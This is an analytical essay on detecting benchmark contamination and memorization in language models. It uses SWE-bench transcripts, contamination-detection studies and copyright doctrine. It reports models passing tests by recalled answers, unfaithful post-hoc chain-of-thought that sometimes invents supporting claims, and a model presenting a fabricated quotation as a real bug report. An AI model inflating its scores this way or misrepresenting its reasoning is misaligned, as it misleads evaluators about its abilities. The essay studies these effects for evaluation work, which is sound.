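| N-gram search | Text shared with the training data | Nothing; it assumes long matches are rarely accidental | Yes, if the search is for answers; rarely for long questions |
| Partial prompt | Whether the model completes an item | It would seldom write the real ending | Yes, especially with short endings |
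| Guided completion | How much the benchmark's name helps | The name would not help | Less often; a house style can |
| Perplexity and Min-K% | How predictable a text is | It would find the text more surprising | Yes |
| Dataset inference | Predictability pooled over many items | It would find both sets equally predictable | Yes, if the suspected set has more stock text |
| Repeated outputs (CDD) | How much the model repeats itself | Its answers would vary | Yes, very easily |
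| Benchmark order | Preference for the published order | All orders would be equally likely | No |
| Masked wrong option | Whether the model can restore it | It could not guess the option | Yes, if the option is an obvious one |
| Original among paraphrases | Whether the model picks the original | It would choose at random | Seldom applies to dictated answers; natural wording can |
| Canary or watermark | Whether the model knows an inserted string | It would almost never produce the string | No |
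| CoDeC | Whether a sample item lowers confidence | The sample would help | Not directly; a familiar style can |

### Do shared wrong answers prove copying?

Language models' mistakes often have shared causes, unlike those of honest exam candidates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice.

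This difference affects how strongly shared mistakes suggest copying. If a copier always reproduces the original's error, one match has a likelihood ratio of 3 against random guessing, but only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, against an ordinary pair of models. Ten matches would give a ratio of 59,049 against random guessing and about 165 against an ordinary pair, and even the lower figure assumes the matches are independent.

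More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, including when they came from different companies. This is easier to explain by the questions than by copying, because the questions that good models still get wrong often have one very tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question agreed on the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Answering habits can also produce matching errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, though it came mostly from one small model. Rotating the answer options exposes this preference.

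Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options in a way an evaluator could adopt. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would coincide anyway. They then computed

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

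so that 0 means no more agreement than expected. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose open-ended writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most. (They judged likeness by how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together, after allowing for how often each character occurred.) Tempting options therefore explain a lot of the agreement but not all of it. What is left could come from common training data or similar training methods, as well as from one model learning from another.

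Forecasting is a cleaner case because a model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 on the 414 questions that passed a check for leaks. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable for both people and models, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

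Shared errors can still be convincing evidence when two models' wrong answers match almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the roughly 3,100 questions both got wrong, differing on about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Tempting options can't plausibly explain such a close match, and some common origin is by far the most likely explanation.

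However, the answers alone don't show what that origin was. One model could be a version of the other, or both could derive from a third. *TokenPrint* (2026), which presents a method for tracing how models are related, found strong similarities even between models that share no weights. It recommends judging any pair against groups of models whose relationship is known. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that claims about copied weights or common training data need evidence beyond similar responses.

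These comparisons were not designed to detect whether a model memorized a test. Agreement with the benchmark's answer key is more useful for that than agreement between models. When an answer in the key is wrong, and models that could not have seen the key nearly always answer correctly, a model that repeats the key's mistake is probably reciting it. The match is not evidence of memorization if unexposed models often make the same mistake, since the mistake is then easy to make without seeing the key.

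## Applying the courts' filter to benchmark answers

Most reference solutions contain no telltale mistake, but many combine parts that almost any competent solver would write with parts that few would. The filter that courts took from *Altai* can help an evaluator separate the two kinds of parts. The version below adapts that filter for AI evaluations and is not an established test.

1. Record what the model had when it answered, including the prompt, any hints, and the code and tools it could use.
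2. Before reading the model's answer, break the reference solution into elements, from the final result through the method, the location of the change and the names down to the exact wording.
3. Strike out whatever the prompt or the code supplied.
4. Strike out whatever a correct answer must contain.
5. Strike out stock practice, meaning what most programmers or mathematicians would do by habit.
6. Find out how often solvers who never saw the reference solution produce each remaining element, then check whether the model's answer contains it.

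For the website patch, this removes `age >= 18` and leaves the comment about Marta. Longer programs need more levels in step 2. In the brief that Digital Law Online reproduces, computer scientists suggest describing a program's sequence of operations, data structures, data flow and text organization.

The filter's result depends on what the model was given. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's problems and published one transcript from each. A model taking the benchmark gets the full bug report and the project's code, but the models in these transcripts got much less. The same element of an answer can therefore show that a model in the transcripts had retained something, even if it can't show that a model taking the benchmark needed memory to pass.

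### A guard in the wrong place

GPT-5.2's transcript concerns a problem called django-11451. Django's `authenticate` function looked up users in its database even when nobody had supplied a username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the problem's identifier and the end of its title, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 completed the title, named the right file and function, and wrote a guard (a check that makes a function stop early):

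```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The reference solution adds the same two lines, and OpenAI says the model "outputs the exact gold patch".

Solvers would not have to think of those lines themselves. The benchmark gives them Augustin's report, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, which suggests the guard word for word and marks its place in the function with a comment. Step 3 therefore removes the whole patch.

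GPT-5.2 did not have the report during the questioning, so the filter removes fewer details from its answer. It removes the check on `username`, which follows from the hint, and `return`, which is the ordinary way to leave a Python function early. The hint doesn't mention the password, but a careful programmer might check it anyway, since logging in requires both. A correct fix also seems to need the password check, because Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a later copy of Django's tests, requires that a login attempt with a username but no password make no database query. The password check is therefore only modest evidence that GPT-5.2 had seen the report, the patch or a later version of Django.

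The two patches also differ. Django lets a site identify users by another field, such as an email address. If `username` is empty, the function looks for that field instead, and the reference solution puts the guard after this step. GPT-5.2 put it before, which would lock out anyone who logs in by email. Another test in the Debian file logs in by email, so GPT-5.2's version would fail it. GPT-5.2 also began the function with `UserModel = get_user_model()`, a line the benchmark's version does not have there. It had labeled its patch "approximate, from memory", which is more accurate than OpenAI's description.

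An element that correctness dictates can still be evidence when the answers *don't* match. If GPT-5.2 had put the guard in the right place, that would have meant little, because a working fix has to put it there. Putting it in the wrong place counts against word-for-word recall. Suppose a model replaying the patch would include the password check 90 percent of the time and misplace the guard 10 percent of the time, while a model working from the hint would do so 20 and 40 percent of the time. The likelihood ratios are 4.5 for the password check and 0.25 for the misplaced guard. If the two are independent, they multiply to about 1.1, so the evidence nearly cancels out. (These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

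### A comment that the fix deletes

Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced more text. GPT-5 prompted it about astropy-13236, a problem from a Python astronomy library, and described the issue as stopping an automatic conversion of certain data tables. Opus named the right file and function, then reproduced verbatim a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it.

The reference solution deletes all six of those lines. Before starting work, a solver taking the benchmark has them in both Astropy's unfixed code and the issue. Lightrun's copy of the issue, *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, quotes them in full.

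Opus had neither the code nor the issue during the questioning. The comment reads "Structured ndarray gets viewed as a mixin unless already a valid mixin class", and hardly anyone would arrive at that wording independently. The transcript is excellent evidence that Opus had memorized a piece of Astropy's source code, but not that it had memorized the fix, since it could have learned the lines from an older copy of Astropy or from the issue. OpenAI blurs this distinction by calling the four lines the change that the fix "introduced".

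The fix is to delete the lines, and GPT-5's question had already revealed most of that. Solvers still had one real choice, between removing the code immediately, as the reference solution does, and warning users first and removing it in a later version, as the issue proposed. Opus wrote that the original change "removed/changed" the code, which doesn't show that it remembered which option the reference solution used.

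Even a definite answer would have been weak evidence of memorization. If half of unexposed solvers would delete the code immediately, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. The choice could still affect the score, because a solver who added only the warning would leave the conversion in place, and tests of the new behavior would presumably fail.

### A pattern with two possible openings

Of the three transcripts, the one from Google's Gemini 3 Flash is the strongest evidence of memorization. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the identifier, `django__django-11099`, and asked for the problem description and the patch.

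The problem concerns the pattern Django uses to check usernames, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `$` should mark the end of the name, but in Python it also allows a line break there. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, proposed changing both ends of the pattern, to `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. A contributor working on the patch found that `\A` and `^` behave identically in this case and went back to `^`. The reference solution is therefore `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, with the old opening and Grosse's ending.

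Gemini wrote the same pattern. The table shows how the filter treats each part of Gemini's answer for a solver who has the report and the code.

| Element | Gemini's version | Does it survive the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the problem | Correct | No, the report states it |
| `\Z` at the end | Matches | No, Grosse proposed it |
| `^` at the start | Matches | Yes, but the only likely alternative is `\A` |
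| Error message beside the pattern | Matches | No, it is in the file |
| Line numbers of the change | Match | No, they follow from the file |

The ending `\Z` is also standard practice in Django. An earlier Django security notice had explained that several other validators accepted line breaks for the same reason. The filter doesn't remove the opening `^`, but many solvers would keep it because it was already there. A match on this patch would be very weak evidence that a model had memorized it.

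The questioning gives a different result, because Gemini had neither the report nor the file. The number 11099 identifies the proposed change on GitHub, the site that hosts Django's code. Nobody could tell from the number that the change concerned usernames, so Gemini must have retained some link between the two. The matching line numbers are further evidence, although a model that had memorized the file could have worked them out by counting. A standard patch shows three unchanged lines before each change, so the first pattern is on line 10 of a very short file.

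Gemini's mistakes help show what it had memorized. It presented its problem description as a quotation, but most of the text after the opening words isn't Grosse's. It also attributed the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` to the report, which had proposed `\A` instead of `^` at the start. Gemini seems to have memorized the fix and made up a report to fit it.

The error message in Gemini's version refers to "English letters", as the file did when Django fixed the problem. Django's documentation contains the new pattern, but its error message refers to "unaccented lowercase a-z and uppercase A-Z letters". Gemini therefore most likely learned the fix from the patch, or from a later release that still had the old message.

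### When the report contains the answer

All three reports contain either a working fix or the code to delete. A capable model could probably have solved the two Django problems without having seen them before, and perhaps the Astropy problem too. The transcripts are therefore much stronger evidence that the models had memorized text than that their scores were inflated.

Reports like these are common. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review that found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67 percent of successful patches. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) searched 199 benchmark issues for the name or path of a file that the reference solution changes. Of these, 63 contained one, as did 57 of 199 matched control issues. The search looked only for exact matches, so the true rates are probably higher. When an issue contains the file's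 name, a model that names the right file may simply have read it there.

### Names that the task never mentions

Some tests have the opposite problem, because a solver can pass them only by choosing the same name as the original programmer, even though other names would work equally well. A pass is stronger evidence of memorization when the name is harder to guess.

OpenAI's `get_annotation` example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The GitHub issue behind the task, *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, is a request for diagrams that show the data types programmers have declared. It names no function. The tests import `get_annotation` and a second new function, `infer_node`, from a particular file. If either is missing from that file, Python stops with an error before running any test that depends on the import.

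The name `get_annotation` is fairly easy to guess, because "annotation" is Python's own term for a declared type and the file, pylint's *utils.py*, also contains functions called `get_visibility` and `get_default_options`. The name `infer_node` is harder to guess. The code already uses a method called `infer`, but the new function returns a set of types, so `infer_types` would have been at least as natural. The solver also has to decide to write separate functions and put them in that file. The original programmer did this to make the code reusable, but the issue didn't ask for reusable code.

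Suppose a third of unexposed solvers put new functions in that file, half of those choose `get_annotation`, and one in twenty of the remaining group also chooses `infer_node`. Then 1 solver in 120 gets past the import. If a model that memorized the patch does so 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.9 × 120, or 108. With `get_annotation` alone, it would be only 5.4. (These rates are invented too.)

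The parameter `edit_only` is weaker evidence than OpenAI's view of its task's difficulty suggests. In *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham had complained that Django offered no way to create an "edit only" view of existing records. Python names can't contain spaces, so `edit_only` is an obvious name for the missing option.

Two programmers worked on Graham's request before the reference solution existed. Rav (2016), in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, proposed calling the option `can_create`. parthvpatil (2019), in *GSoC Task 6*, described adding a parameter called `edit_only` and considered the task "pretty straight-forward". The name in the reference solution may have come from parthvpatil's attempt, but parthvpatil could not have copied it from the reference solution.

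One match in two attempts barely narrows the true rate, which could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, but it does make very low rates implausible. If only one solver in 1,000 would choose the name, the chance of seeing it at least once in two independent attempts would be about 0.2 percent. So `edit_only` is much weaker evidence than the fictitious entries in Rural's telephone directory.

GPT-5.2's remark about when Django added the parameter is more revealing than the parameter's name, because the model could not have learned from Graham's request that Django later adopted such a parameter. The version number adds less, because the model could see that it was working on a development version of Django 4.1.

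### What remains of a contest answer

The final answer to a contest problem is wholly dictated by the problem. For example, the AIME problem about 17 and 97 is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that meet this condition are 21 and 49, which add up to 70. Everyone who solves the problem correctly gets 70, whether or not they have seen the official answer.

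A correct answer can still be surprising from a particular model. If a model usually solves 5 percent of problems this hard, and would give the right answer 95 percent of the time if it had memorized it, then the correct answer, 70, has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of memorization. For a model that usually solves 95 percent of them, the ratio is 1. The filter assumes the solver could have worked out the correct answer independently, and an evaluator needs scores on comparable new problems to check that assumption.

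The evaluator can examine the method, notation and any recalled wording in the response. The method is weak evidence of memorization here, because subtracting a multiple of b + 7 is a standard step. The letter b is also weak evidence, because the problem supplies it. An unusual method, or an arbitrary symbol that also appears in a published solution, would be better evidence, and a detour that contributes nothing to the answer would be better still.

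Recalled problem text can be stronger evidence than any of these. In examples from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, base models wrote out the next questions in the benchmark's order, and for GSM8K the worked solutions too. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base continued from problem 66 of HumanEval to problem 67 and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from problem 67. None of this text was in the prompt. The filter keeps the order, the wording and the misspelling, because solving problem 66 requires none of them.

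### Measuring how generic an element is

Steps 5 and 6 require some idea of what other solvers would write. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv et al., 2024) suggests using a generative model's own outputs to measure how generic an element is, to help courts identify *scènes à faire* and other unoriginal material. Generative models tend to reproduce what is common in their training data, so an element that a model produces readily may be common in the culture too.

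They illustrate the idea with three small experiments. In the first, they trained an image model on 10,000 pictures that each showed either 2 or 10 circles. Some of the 1,000 pictures it then generated had other numbers of circles, but 2 and 10 were the most common.

They also hid part of an image and had Stable Diffusion, a public image model, fill the gap. It replaced a dog on a bench with more of the bench. When they hid the apple that covers the man's face in René Magritte's *The Son of Man*, the model mostly drew men's faces, even when the prompt named the painting. By this measure, the bench and the face are generic, but the apple is not.

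For text, they gave the language model GPT-2 all but the last word of an idiom. It completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth" at a probability of 0.74. But for "play it by", the most likely ending was "yourself", at 0.37, not "ear". "Play it by ear" is a cliché, so a low probability doesn't show that an expression is original.

An evaluator can't use this method to determine whether a model derived its answer. GPT-2 can produce "put words in someone's mouth" because the phrase appeared many times in its training data, as Hacohen and colleagues point out. The phrase is generic, but the model learned it as a fixed expression. A benchmark solution that appears on 50 websites would look generic in the same way. Hacohen and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the training data, which would help if the search also caught reworded copies.

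A safer measurement would come from a different model, one that finished training before anyone wrote the reference solution. An evaluator could give that model the same problem 1,000 times and count how often each element appears. If an element never appears, its true rate for that model is probably below 0.3 percent (the 95 percent upper limit). If a model that had memorized the solution would produce the element 60 percent of the time, the ratio of the two rates is at least 200.

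No such model is available for the older problems in SWE-bench Verified, because language models could barely program when those problems arose. For those, the evaluator would need human programmers who don't know the project, or earlier attempts like those of Rav and parthvpatil.

### Who decides what is dictated?

People will disagree about what a task dictates. In their brief on software cases, the computer scientists expected experts to disagree even about how to describe a program. They recommended that courts make both sides give technical reasons for their choices, and that courts consider appointing a neutral expert. An evaluator could similarly have two people mark the reference solution separately, then publish their reasons and rate of agreement.

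A language model can do part of this work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. It looked for requirements the instructions omitted and parts of the solution they gave away. Long lists of requirements were a warning sign because they often restated the reference patch. Together with a study of failed attempts, the review flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. However, a model used as the filter may also have memorized the reference solution, and so overrate how natural the solution's choices are.

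Evaluators can settle some disputes about correctness by changing one element of the reference solution and rerunning the tests. Replacing `^` with `\A` in the username pattern should make no difference, so a correct solution does not need `^`. Moving the guard in `authenticate` to GPT-5.2's position should cause a failure, so the guard's original position is necessary for correctness. This check gives the wrong answer when the tests are too strict. Renaming `get_annotation` would cause a failure even though the program would work just as well, so someone still has to compare the tests with the task.

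For step 6, measurement is better than judgment, because it is difficult for anyone who has seen an answer to judge how many others would have found it. OpenAI's reviewers were experienced engineers, but OpenAI still classed the `edit_only` task as almost impossible even though a programmer had already thought of the name. The reviewers did have other reasons to be careful, since an unstated name is a flaw in a test even if half of all solvers would guess it.

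### How much memorization the filter discards

The filter will miss a lot of real memorization. A model might recite the guard from django-11451 every time, but if Augustin's report is in the prompt, nothing in the model's patch would show this. When no free choices are left, the correct result is "no verdict", and it would be a mistake to count the answer as derived.

Suppose 150 of a benchmark's 500 reference solutions each contain a free choice that unexposed solvers make 1 percent of the time, and a model reproduces that choice in 45 of them. Chance would account for one or two matches, so the evaluator can conclude that the model memorized roughly 43 of those solutions. The evaluator can't safely assume the same rate for the other 350, because they are probably shorter and may be easier to remember.

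Discarding whole problems also changes what an evaluator measures. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* removed every pair of issues in which either text named a file to change. That eliminated 98 of 199 pairs, with losses ranging from 26.7 percent for the Sphinx project to 76 percent for scikit-learn. The remaining benchmark issues were much shorter, at 172 words compared with 328. Removing only single elements of an answer avoids some of this loss because the rest stays in the comparison.

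*SWE Atlas* (2026) compares each successful patch with the whole reference solution, without filtering, and looks for a cluster of nearly identical pairs, which a model reciting its answers would produce. This is reasonable for the tasks where *SWE Atlas* uses it, because there are many ways to reorganize code or write tests. For a fix like `age >= 18`, the same comparison would flag nearly every correct patch, memorized or not.

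*SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench versions for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. If such a screen counts matches that the problem itself dictates, it will remove problems that the model solved independently, which will tend to be easy ones with short fixes.

An evaluator with reliable rates for every element would not need to exclude any. They could weight each match by its likelihood ratio, grouping related elements together. The filter is a cruder method for when those rates are unknown. It treats a ratio that is probably close to 1 as exactly 1, which loses a little evidence but prevents forty trivial matches from adding up to a finding of memorization.

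### An experiment that could validate the filter

Researchers need to test the filter on answers whose origin they know. They could take 400 bug fixes made after an open model's training ended, split them at random into two halves, and continue training two copies of the model, each on a different half. Only one copy would have trained on any given fix, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results.

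Reviewers would mark the dictated elements and free choices in all 400 reference solutions without knowing which copy had seen which solutions. Both copies would then attempt every problem, given the usual bug report and code. If the filter works, exposure should leave the match rate for dictated elements about the same and make free choices match much more often. If the copy that never saw a fix often makes the same "free" choices, the reviewers have misjudged them. If exposure also makes dictated elements match much more often, the filter is discarding useful evidence.

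With 400 answers from unexposed copies, the researchers would be able to measure a false-positive rate of 5 percent to within about 2 percentage points. They should also test the filter against a plain comparison of whole patches to see whether the extra work improves the results. They could also train some copies on the bug reports and later releases but not the patches, to measure how often the filter mistakes knowledge of the project for knowledge of the fix.

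Such an experiment would probably overestimate the detection rate for a commercial model. Fixes added at the end of training are easier to recall than a page that appeared once, months earlier, so the researchers would need to vary the number of copies of each fix and the amount of ordinary text that follows them. The false-positive rate isn't affected by this, because it comes from copies of the model that weren't trained on the fix. But it would need to be measured again for stronger models, which may more often make the same seemingly arbitrary choices as good human programmers.

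## Whether visible reasoning or failed recall shows independent derivation

When an answer contains no free choices to compare, an evaluator can still examine how the model produced it. Courts do this when they have records, such as the Bee Gees' work tape or Altai's account of its clean rewrite. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to judge a model's written reasoning by whether the steps are valid and whether they actually led to the answer. They point out that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can't carry out a search of unpredictable length in one go and has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. On a hard enough problem, the written steps should therefore be part of how the model reaches its answer.

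A record of the process can also hurt the person who offers it. In *Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton*, Judge Nelson (2000) upheld a $5.4 million jury award over Bolton's "Love Is a Wonderful Thing", which resembled an Isley Brothers single with the same title. The evidence that Bolton had heard the single was weak, since the single never reached the top 100. To prove independent creation, Bolton produced a tape of himself and Andrew Goldmark writing the song. On the tape, Bolton asks whether they are writing Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful". The trial judge thought a jury could infer that Bolton was half remembering the Isley Brothers' song and had the wrong singer in mind. Nelson admitted that the appeals court might not have reached the same conclusion as the jury about access.

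GPT-5.2's remark about when Django added `edit_only` counts against the model in much the same way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites another example from a 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker, who found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's work contained traces of hidden grading rules that were not in the task instructions. Such slips are good evidence of recall, but their absence is much weaker evidence of derivation.

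### Nine problems, five attempts each

The March 2026 paper *Cross-Context Verification* tries to distinguish recall from reasoning by having a model solve the same problem repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine problems from SWE-bench Verified five times each, starting every attempt in a new session with only the bug report. The sampling settings added no randomness, but answers could still vary because of small differences in how servers process requests. The method assumes that a memorized patch will come out the same every time and that a reasoned one will not.

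The contamination score combines likeness to the reference solution with consistency:

score = 0.5 × average likeness + 0.3 × (1 − variety among the patches) + 0.2 × (1 − spread in likeness)

A score of 0.6 or more counts as contamination. A separate check is whether the output begins with analysis or with the patch. In the table, variety ranges from 0 (identical patches) to 1, and the test results come from separate runs.

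| Problem | Group before the experiment | Variety | Seconds | Tokens | Passed tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspected contamination | 0.000 | 4.5 | 154 | 5 of 5 | Recall |
| django-11099 | Suspected contamination | 0.000 | 5.5 | 256 | 5 of 5 | Recall |
| astropy-7606 | Faulty tests | 0.002 | 7.3 | 473 | 0 of 5 | Recall |
| astropy-13236 | Suspected contamination | 0.451 | 16.8 | 1,156 | 0 of 5 | Reasoning |
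| matplotlib-20488 | Faulty tests | 0.557 | 19.1 | 1,246 | 0 of 5 | Reasoning |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 0.581 | 17.0 | 1,084 | 0 of 5 | Reasoning |
| sklearn-14894 | Control | 0.592 | 16.5 | 1,164 | 0 of 5 | Reasoning |
| django-10097 | Faulty tests | 0.699 | 19.9 | 1,320 | 0 of 5 | Reasoning |
| xarray-3151 | Control | 0.714 | 21.4 | 1,424 | 0 of 5 | Reasoning |

The three "recall" problems took 5.77 seconds on average, and the other six took 18.45. All 15 attempts at the recall problems went straight to the patch, while all 30 attempts at the others began with analysis. The paper reports perfect separation between the two groups, with a p-value of about 0.012.

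That p-value means very little because the problems were grouped by score, and splitting nine scores at 0.6 always puts the higher ones in one group. The groups set before the experiment allow a fairer comparison. In those, one of the three suspected problems, astropy-13236, scored below two of the other six, which raises the p-value to about 0.048. But even those groups are based on OpenAI's transcripts of other models, so nobody knows which of the nine solutions Opus 4.6 had memorized.

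The model was quicker on some problems because it wrote less, so the response times add almost nothing to the other evidence. A delay of two seconds plus one second for every 75 tokens predicts all nine average times to within about a second.

A more serious problem is that none of the 30 attempts classed as genuine reasoning passed the tests. (Two of those six problems had suspect tests, and the controls were hard by design.) The experiment therefore compares short, successful answers with long, unsuccessful ones. The sample contains no *correct* answer that a model derived, which is the kind an evaluator needs to recognize.

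The two successful fixes are also the ones whose bug reports, by Augustin and Grosse, reveal the solution. A capable model could write the same short patch five times without having seen either fix. The paper's best evidence of memory is that these patches fitted into Django's code although, by the paper's account, the model was not given that code. A patch has to quote the lines around a change, and Grosse's report does not include them. This shows that the model remembered the file, but a model that knows the file can derive the fix from the report.

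Consistency also carries too much weight. If all five patches are identical, they score 0.5 before anyone compares them with the reference solution, and a likeness of only 0.2 brings them to the threshold. As a result, astropy-7606 counted as contaminated with a likeness of 0.283. The paper suggests that the model had memorized another solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but the model may have found the same fix obvious each time. Sela's repeated-output test has the same weakness.

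The paper's reclassification of astropy-13236 is more useful. OpenAI had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from this problem, but Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches and reasoned before each one. That is fair evidence that Opus 4.6 was not replaying a single stored patch. The paper also calls the earlier label a false positive, which doesn't follow. The earlier evidence showed that a different model, Opus 4.5, remembered Astropy's source code, and Opus 4.6 may well remember it too. The paper is right that a contamination finding applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

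### Reasoning written after the answer

A model can write out reasoning after it has already settled on an answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They then used the difference between the average activity before "yes" answers and the average before "no" answers to predict the model's answers to new questions. On three of the tasks, this method ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case 81 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

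Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues could change answers by pushing the models' internal activity toward "yes" or "no". The models' reasoning then sometimes included false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

By contrast, written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the fourth task, logical deduction, from 65.4 to 89.6 percent, and the answers were harder to predict in advance. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy MMLU questions that mostly require recall, they could read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before its text revealed it. Stopping early saved up to 80 percent of the tokens at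 similar accuracy, compared with up to 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

These findings fit a pattern that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) draws from earlier studies. Models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but their written reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to perform well. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information from the prompt reaches the answer. It passes through the written steps when the reasoning is faithful and bypasses them when it is not, even though the steps may look sufficient to produce the answer.

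An evaluator might therefore remove or alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. This helps, but a change doesn't prove that the model needed the steps. Of Cox and colleagues' tasks, reasoning contributed least to accuracy in spotting anachronisms, which the models could do without it. Yet every model changed more than half of its answers on that task when given misleading reasoning.

Whether a model needs its written steps does not reliably show whether it recalled or derived an answer. A model that settles on an answer early may have recalled it, or may have found the question easy enough to work out at once. A model that needs its written steps may be reciting them, just as some people can remember the last line of a song only by singing it from the beginning. For example, a model that has memorized a published proof might reach the conclusion only by writing out the proof, so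 removing the steps would make it fail even though it never derived the answer.

### When a model cannot recite the test

The opposite inference, that a model must have derived an answer because it can't recite the source, depends on how often recall tests catch memorized answers. Suppose a test catches 30 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74. It would lower the probability of memorization from 50 percent to 42. If the test catches only 10 percent, the ratio is 0.95 and a negative result is nearly worthless. (The rates are invented.)

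Later training can make contamination harder to detect without removing its benefit to scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on clean questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

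| | Contaminated model | Clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 38.4 | 8.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.6 | 40.5 | 5.0 |

More than half of the inflation remained after reinforcement learning, but detection got worse. Before reinforcement learning, the best of ten detection methods ranked a practiced question above an unpracticed one 89 percent of the time, and simpler methods such as Min-K% did so about 73 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues report that all ten methods performed worse afterward and kept getting worse over a longer run of 156 training steps. They expect much longer training to bring every method close to chance, although they did not train for that long.

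The paper traces the effect to the part of the training method that includes clipping. Training the model on its own correct answers without that part left the signal intact, and adding that part weakened it. The model had become similarly confident about practiced and unpracticed questions, which made methods that look for a gap in confidence less effective.

Detection was even harder when Wang and colleagues made contamination the last step in training a model that could already reason well. The model's scores rose sharply, yet almost every detection method performed near chance. The model also became more confident about unseen questions of the same kind. This resembles the MuSR result, in which practice on half of a benchmark helped equally with the other half. Some of the gain may therefore be skill, and a failed recall test can't show how much.

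Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the advantage from leaked items can also fade and then return in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, widened the contaminated models' lead almost entirely on the leaked benchmarks. But reinforcement learning also gave them an advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two related benchmarks that had not leaked.

So the leaked items seem to have taught those models something more general. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the items helped because they were good training material and their format exactly matched the evaluation prompt. The difference was clearer in larger models, whose gains from leaked items became more specific to the leaked mathematics benchmark under supervised fine-tuning and less specific under reinforcement learning. The experiment used four small models, and its error bars don't include variation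 between training runs.

The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues tracked signs of exposure, while Kocyigit and Yildirim tracked scores. A model can lose the signs of exposure but keep the higher score. This could also explain why the distilled models in Anand's audit lack recall. An evaluator may find no inflation by testing only the base model, or no recall by testing only the finished model.

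### Unconscious copying

Copyright law has long distinguished honestly forgetting a source from creating something independently. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) considered whether George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit by the Chiffons. Both songs repeat one short phrase four times and then a second phrase three or four times, with the same grace note (a brief ornamental note) in the second repetition. Harrison's own expert said each phrase was in the public domain, but he had never seen them in this sequence elsewhere.

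Harrison gave a detailed account of the song's origin. He had slipped away from a press conference in Copenhagen and started playing two guitar chords while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna". The melody took shape about a week later in a London studio, where the singer Billy Preston was recording. Harrison could not say who had come up with the notes. Owen believed that neither man knew he was using the older song, but still found infringement. Owen concluded that Harrison had settled on the combination because "his subconscious knew it already had worked".

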